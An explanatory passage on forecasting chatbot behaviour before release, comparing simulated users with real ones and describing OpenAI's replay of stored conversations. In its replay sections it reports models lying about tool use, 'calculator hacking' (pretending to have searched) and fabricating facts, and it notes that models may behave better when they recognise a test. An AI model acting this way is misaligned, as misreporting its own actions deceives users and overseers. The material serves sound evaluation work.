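Wizard of Oz trials and most red-teaming need people to write the prompts, which limits how many prompts a developer can collect. To avoid recruiting people, a developer can have a language model write prompts as a simulated user, or replay an earlier system's stored conversations to a new model. A simulated user is the reverse of an LLM wizard, because the model plays the user instead of the system.

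Both methods can produce hundreds of thousands of conversations, so they are less likely than a small trial to miss rare prompts. But a simulated user may write things that people wouldn't, and stored conversations only show what people wanted from the earlier system.

### A community populated before launch

In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to help people design online communities. A designer who tests a new forum on a dozen friends probably won't see any trolls, so the researchers built SimReddit, a tool for planning communities on the discussion site Reddit. The designer describes the community's purpose and rules, along with about ten example members. GPT-3 then generates a thousand more members and their posts and replies.

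One example is a community for researchers writing papers for a computing conference. A simulated doctoral student posts that she feels stuck, and a simulated professor advises her to take a break. A troll tells her to consider another field. After the designer adds rules asking members to be encouraging and to criticise the writing rather than the writer, the tool generates far fewer posts like the troll's. The designer can also generate other versions of the thread, such as one where a stranger tries to sell the student coaching.

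To test whether the posts were believable, Park and colleagues recreated 50 communities that had started after GPT-3's release. They showed readers one real and one generated conversation from each, and readers mistook the generated one for the real one 41 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But a believable conversation isn't necessarily a good forecast, just as someone can write a believable complaint about a hotel without knowing what its guests will complain about.

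The researchers also had 16 designers use the tool to plan their own communities. One designer, planning a community for events around Pittsburgh, hadn't considered that people might use it to find company for sightseeing. Another hadn't thought about Russian trolls changing the tone of a discussion of international affairs. Designers used such discoveries to improve their rules. The study doesn't show whether real members would have done these things, and Park and colleagues don't present the tool as a way to predict the future. Designers also can't use it to estimate how common trolling will be, because they can ask for trolls, as in the paper's example of a member who is "a struggling musician and a troll".

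SimReddit can show people reacting to each other, which a trial with one participant at a time can't. It might have led Microsoft to consider how a crowd could gang up on Tay. But without access to the bot, a simulated crowd couldn't have found the weakness that Tay's attackers exploited.

### Simulated customers compared with people

A simulated user of an AI system has to write a first prompt and then respond to the system's replies. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this using τ-bench, a test of AI agents that handle customer service for an airline and a shop. Each task describes a customer's goal, and a language model normally plays the customer.

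In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. All of them dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other.

Software counted features of the customers' messages, such as polite phrases and order numbers. For each feature, the researchers calculated

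similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the model's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages and people were in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. The researchers averaged such scores within four areas: style, sharing information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors. They added a score for how closely the agent's success rate matched its rate with people, and another for how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent matched human ratings. The average of all six is the User-Sim Index.

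The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100. The groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with each other.

Short messages made up 29 per cent of what people wrote, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o. The simulated customers also tended to give more details at once. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. People complained more ("This is ridiculous"), while some models were more likely to politely suggest trying something else.

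These habits made the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people, but did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, with a rate as high as 77.8 per cent. A developer who relied on simulated customers would therefore overestimate the agent and see too few incomplete or angry messages.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared how 146 people and a set of simulated users asked for help planning trips, meals, presents or a course of study. Except when planning presents, the simulated users were also more likely to ask for a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work step by step. A simulated transcript may therefore have too few of the small requests that people make along the way. The comparison isn't exact, because the people had a wider range of tasks.

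The people in both studies were recruits with assigned tasks, and real users might be even less patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) also points out that a simulated user on τ-bench can't decide against the goal in its instructions. Someone looking at sofas may see the delivery charge and leave, but a model told to buy a sofa will keep trying. Assigned tasks in a trial have the same drawback.

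### Simulated users compared with ChatGPT's users

A better standard is the behaviour of people who came with their own problems. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. A language model summarised what each user had wanted, and 24 simulated users then pursued these goals in new conversations with an assistant.

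Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, responded to answers and provided background. Software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If 2 per cent of real users but only 0.1 per cent of simulated users fall into a cluster, the simulated users are largely missing that behaviour. The reverse would mean that they do something real users seldom do. Missing behaviour lowers coverage, and both errors distort prevalence.

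All 24 simulated users were clearly different from real ones. On a measure where 0 means that two groups behave identically, the best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246, while two groups of real users with similar goals scored 0.028. The gap was larger for writing, where the best score was UserLM-8b's 0.411. That score may overstate how realistic the model is, because its training data included WildChat. Using only the descriptions of users' behaviour, a simple classifier could distinguish real users from simulated ones between 91 and 99.6 per cent of the time.

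The researchers looked more closely at Gemini's messages on coding tasks. Like real users' messages, they included requests for alternatives, rejections of suggestions and reports of errors. Gemini rarely imitated people who wrote tersely or gave orders, and its messages were too friendly, with too many greetings, thanks and goodbyes. The extra thanks are harmless to a developer, but the shortage of terse messages matters more because an assistant may struggle with one such as "still broken".

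Mixing simulated users can help if they behave differently from each other. When Mehri and colleagues picked at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the gap for coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226. Combining two models that behaved alike did not help.

These results show how well a model can act out a goal taken from a real conversation, but not whether it could have guessed that goal. For a new product, the developer would have to invent the goals or ask a model to invent them, and might leave out requests that nobody expects.

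### Do stronger models make better simulated users?

More capable models may be better at imitating people, but the evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues compared their index with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better. More capable GPT models tended to imitate people better, but other companies' models showed no reliable pattern. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap*, larger models were consistently better in only two families, Gemma and gpt-oss. In the Llama family, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) beat one with 70 billion. But two very capable models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were the closest to real users for coding.

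Instructions alone may not be enough to make a simulated user behave like a person. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions based on what they had learned about human customers, then tested the model on 50 tasks. Some features of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training simulated users on real users' messages looks more promising. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared models told to role-play a user with models further trained on users' messages from WildChat. They trained an assistant with each simulated user, then had 283 people judge the assistants. The assistant trained with a basic role-player was no better than the original, winning 51 per cent of comparisons, while the one trained with the WildChat model won 58 per cent. In an automatic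 test, making the simulated user larger improved the assistant only if the simulated user had learned from real messages.

This is indirect evidence about forecasting, since a simulated user could be good for training an assistant and still send the wrong mix of prompts. The method also needs a large collection of messages from a similar system, and a developer who has one may not need a simulated user to find out what people ask.

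### Reactions and averages

A simulated user also has to change its behaviour when the system's replies change. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines what happens when an assistant challenges a user's opinion. The main GPT model's rate of pushback changed far less than that of real users, and the model tended to repeat its request. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users.

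Suppose real users push back after 10 per cent of agreeable replies and 30 per cent of challenging ones. If the old assistant gives equal numbers of each, they push back 20 per cent of the time overall, and a simulated user that pushes back at that rate whatever the reply will match the average. But if the next assistant challenges people in nine replies out of ten, real users will push back 28 per cent of the time, while the simulated user will still do so 20 per cent of the time. A simulated user could mislead a developer in the same way about what people will write after a new kind of refusal.

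Simulated users can also resemble real users on average while pursuing the wrong goals. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, for example by changing their goals or telling them to accept faulty work. Three existing sets of tests each detected only five or six of the faults. The researchers' own tests detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence because they also chose the faults. On its own, their comparison of overall behaviour missed simulated users who stopped too early, because the unaltered ones wrote more messages than real users and cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic.

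These studies all cover ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether simulated users would misuse a system in the same ways or as often as people do. A developer can tell a simulated user to try to get instructions for making a poison, but that is red-teaming by a language model.

### How OpenAI replays conversations

Replay avoids many of these problems because real users wrote the prompts. They knew they were using a machine and had their own reasons for using it. The replies came from a working model, although an older one. Of the five assumptions behind a Wizard of Oz trial, replay still depends mainly on stability, the assumption that people will ask the new model for the same things.

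OpenAI announced its version of replay, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Sample stored conversations. The researchers pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to and including the chosen message and delete what came after it.
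2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers the chosen message in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Grade the reply. Software looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another language model then checks each reply for every kind on the researchers' list.
4. Predict the rates. If 20 in 100,000 replies contain hate speech, the forecast is that 20 in 100,000 will do so after release.
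5. Check after release. The researchers grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

A user might have asked the old model for a letter to her landlord and then written "make it scarier". Replaying the conversation with the new model shows whether it would write a firm letter or an illegal threat.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, including producing forbidden sexual content, inventing facts and lying about tool use.

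The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People with something to hide may be more likely to use a temporary chat or refuse permission, so the sample could contain too few sensitive prompts. Wizard of Oz trials could also collect too few, though for a different reason.

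Replay also depends on the model not recognising that it is being tested, because a model that does may behave better than usual. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real ones, 5.1 per cent of replayed ones and nearly all of those from conventional tests.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used when deciding whether to release a model. The test uses prompts from real users that had made earlier models misbehave. If the new model fails on more of them than the old one, the test predicts that failures will increase after release. Because the test reuses old prompts, the comparison can't show whether replay makes better predictions than a red team looking for new attacks.

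The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content in three releases. In 13 cases, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts predicted it in 7.

This advantage is partly due to extremist content, which accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so the method predicted no change. Excluding those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The researchers also made the forecasts for nine of the 13 cases after the models' release, to see how replay would have done.

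The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test. The researchers registered them before release and revised them afterwards, when they had improved the method but hadn't yet seen the results. These are some of the final figures, as incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
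| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was very good at predicting lies about tools, which became about three times as common, but it wrongly predicted that fabricated facts would halve.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of 1.5-fold across the releases. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. In a product that sends a million replies a day, that would mean 352 incidents a day instead of the predicted 17.

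For GPT-5.4, replay was not significantly better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 (one-sided p = 0.66), though it was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, replay was closer for 8. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell before release which behaviours will change that much.

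Replay can also reveal problems that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automatic search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

### New replies to old prompts

Researchers replay past prompts to predict how a new model will reply. They assume that future prompts will be similar, so replay doesn't predict what people will ask.

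Let q(x) be the share of stored prompts that are of kind x, p(x) the share after release, and f(x) how often the new model misbehaves when it receives that kind. Replay estimates Σ q(x) × f(x), while the actual rate will be Σ p(x) × f(x). Even if the replies are perfectly realistic, the forecast will be wrong by

Σ [p(x) − q(x)] × f(x).

Williams and colleagues estimated how much it matters that replayed conversations come from an older model. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from people's conversations with GPT-5.2, and then from conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Both runs used the same model and test environment, so any difference in the model's behaviour beyond chance came from the conversations. With a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The largest errors, including the 21-fold miss, came mostly from differences between the test environment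 and the real product.

This is useful evidence for the stability assumption because it compares what the same product's users wrote before and after a new release. But it only detects changes that affect the 20 behaviours. If questions about tax rose from 2 to 4 per cent of prompts while questions about travel fell from 4 to 2 per cent, and the model misbehaved equally often on both, the shift would not make the forecast any less accurate. A 2.5-fold error is also large enough to matter if a developer is deciding how many people to hire to review dangerous conversations.

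New releases may not be the main reason behaviour changes. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The researchers caution that OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, but the result still suggests that developers should replay their most recent conversations, because next month's users will probably be more like last month's than last year's.

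It makes sense that prompts were fairly stable between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because the two models came out about three months apart in the same product and had many of the same users. Someone who asked for a packing list in January would probably ask for one in much the same way in March.

Old conversations may not show what users will ask a new kind of product. If an assistant gains the ability to pay bills, its users may start writing "pay the gas but not till friday". The old conversations will contain few such requests, because people knew the assistant couldn't pay bills. If a request never occurs with the old product, so that q(x) is zero, replaying ten times as many conversations won't help. Dahlbäck and colleagues made the same argument in 1993 against studying the users of existing systems. OpenAI warns that past conversations may not match future ones after a major product change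 or the release of a new tool.

Replay also stops after one new reply. The user's next stored message was a response to the old model, so it may no longer make sense. If she wrote "shorter please" and the new model has already given a short answer, the researchers can't use her message to continue the conversation. They could have a simulated user write the next message, but they would then face the problems of simulated users. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. But a developer who wants to know how people will respond to a new refusal still needs other evidence.

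Agents are harder to replay, because running their commands again on live systems could cause real damage. The OpenAI researchers therefore had a language model invent the results of an agent's actions, with help from the original files and records of earlier results. In a sense, this is a Wizard of Oz trial in which the participant is an AI agent. They tested the simulation on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing. Before the simulation had the files and records, the model chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time.

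Even very large samples can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. OpenAI therefore treats replay as an addition to red-teaming.

### WildChat in place of private logs

Outside researchers usually can't replay a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead, by having three GPT-5-series models answer messages from 100,000 of its conversations. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent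 for guessing.

This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old, perhaps partly because many failures don't depend on users' latest habits. A model that tends to invent facts can do so as easily when answering a history question from an old conversation as one from a new conversation.

WildChat was a much worse guide to agent-related behaviour, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times larger in six such categories than in the others. This figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's average error of 3.6-fold across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, six of which are agent-related. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is plausible, because short conversations give a model few opportunities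 to lie about a long job. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations used in the study had no more than two messages from the user, and 3 per cent were just a greeting.

Other companies should be cautious about relying on WildChat, because the researchers checked its forecasts against ChatGPT's data, and WildChat's users had also been talking to OpenAI models. To find out how well WildChat predicts failures in its own product, a company would have to compare the forecast with the product's logs after release.

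### When a trial is still useful

A company about to release a slightly better version of a popular chatbot has little reason to run a Wizard of Oz trial to learn about ordinary prompts. Its stored conversations come from far more people than a trial would include, who wrote for their own reasons.

The case for a trial is stronger when the new system has no predecessor. A hospital planning its first assistant for newly discharged patients has no conversations to replay. It may have records of calls to its nurses, but people can write to a machine differently from how they talk to a nurse. Simulated patients could help the hospital prepare for different ways of describing a swollen leg, but the hospital would have to give them their worries. Real patients in a trial could raise worries the hospital hadn't thought of.

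In other cases, suitable conversations exist but the developer can't use them. A start-up may build its product on another company's model without access to that company's logs, or its own privacy policy may forbid replay. WildChat could help the start-up test for common failures in ordinary chat. It would be much less useful for learning what beekeepers will ask an assistant built for them, so a small trial with beekeepers could be a better start.

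A trial can also help an established company that is adding a new interface or reaching new users. Logs from adults typing at work contain little evidence about what children will say to a speaker in the kitchen. The company could replay its old conversations to check the model's general behaviour, and run a trial only with families. If it already has a working prototype, it still needs to test with families, but they can use the prototype instead of talking to a wizard.

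Developers can also combine the methods. Once a prototype exists, they can have it answer the first prompts from the trial. They can give the participants' goals to simulated users and generate thousands of variations. But if no child in the trial asks the speaker to keep a secret from her parents, the simulated children probably won't either, unless someone at the company thinks of it.
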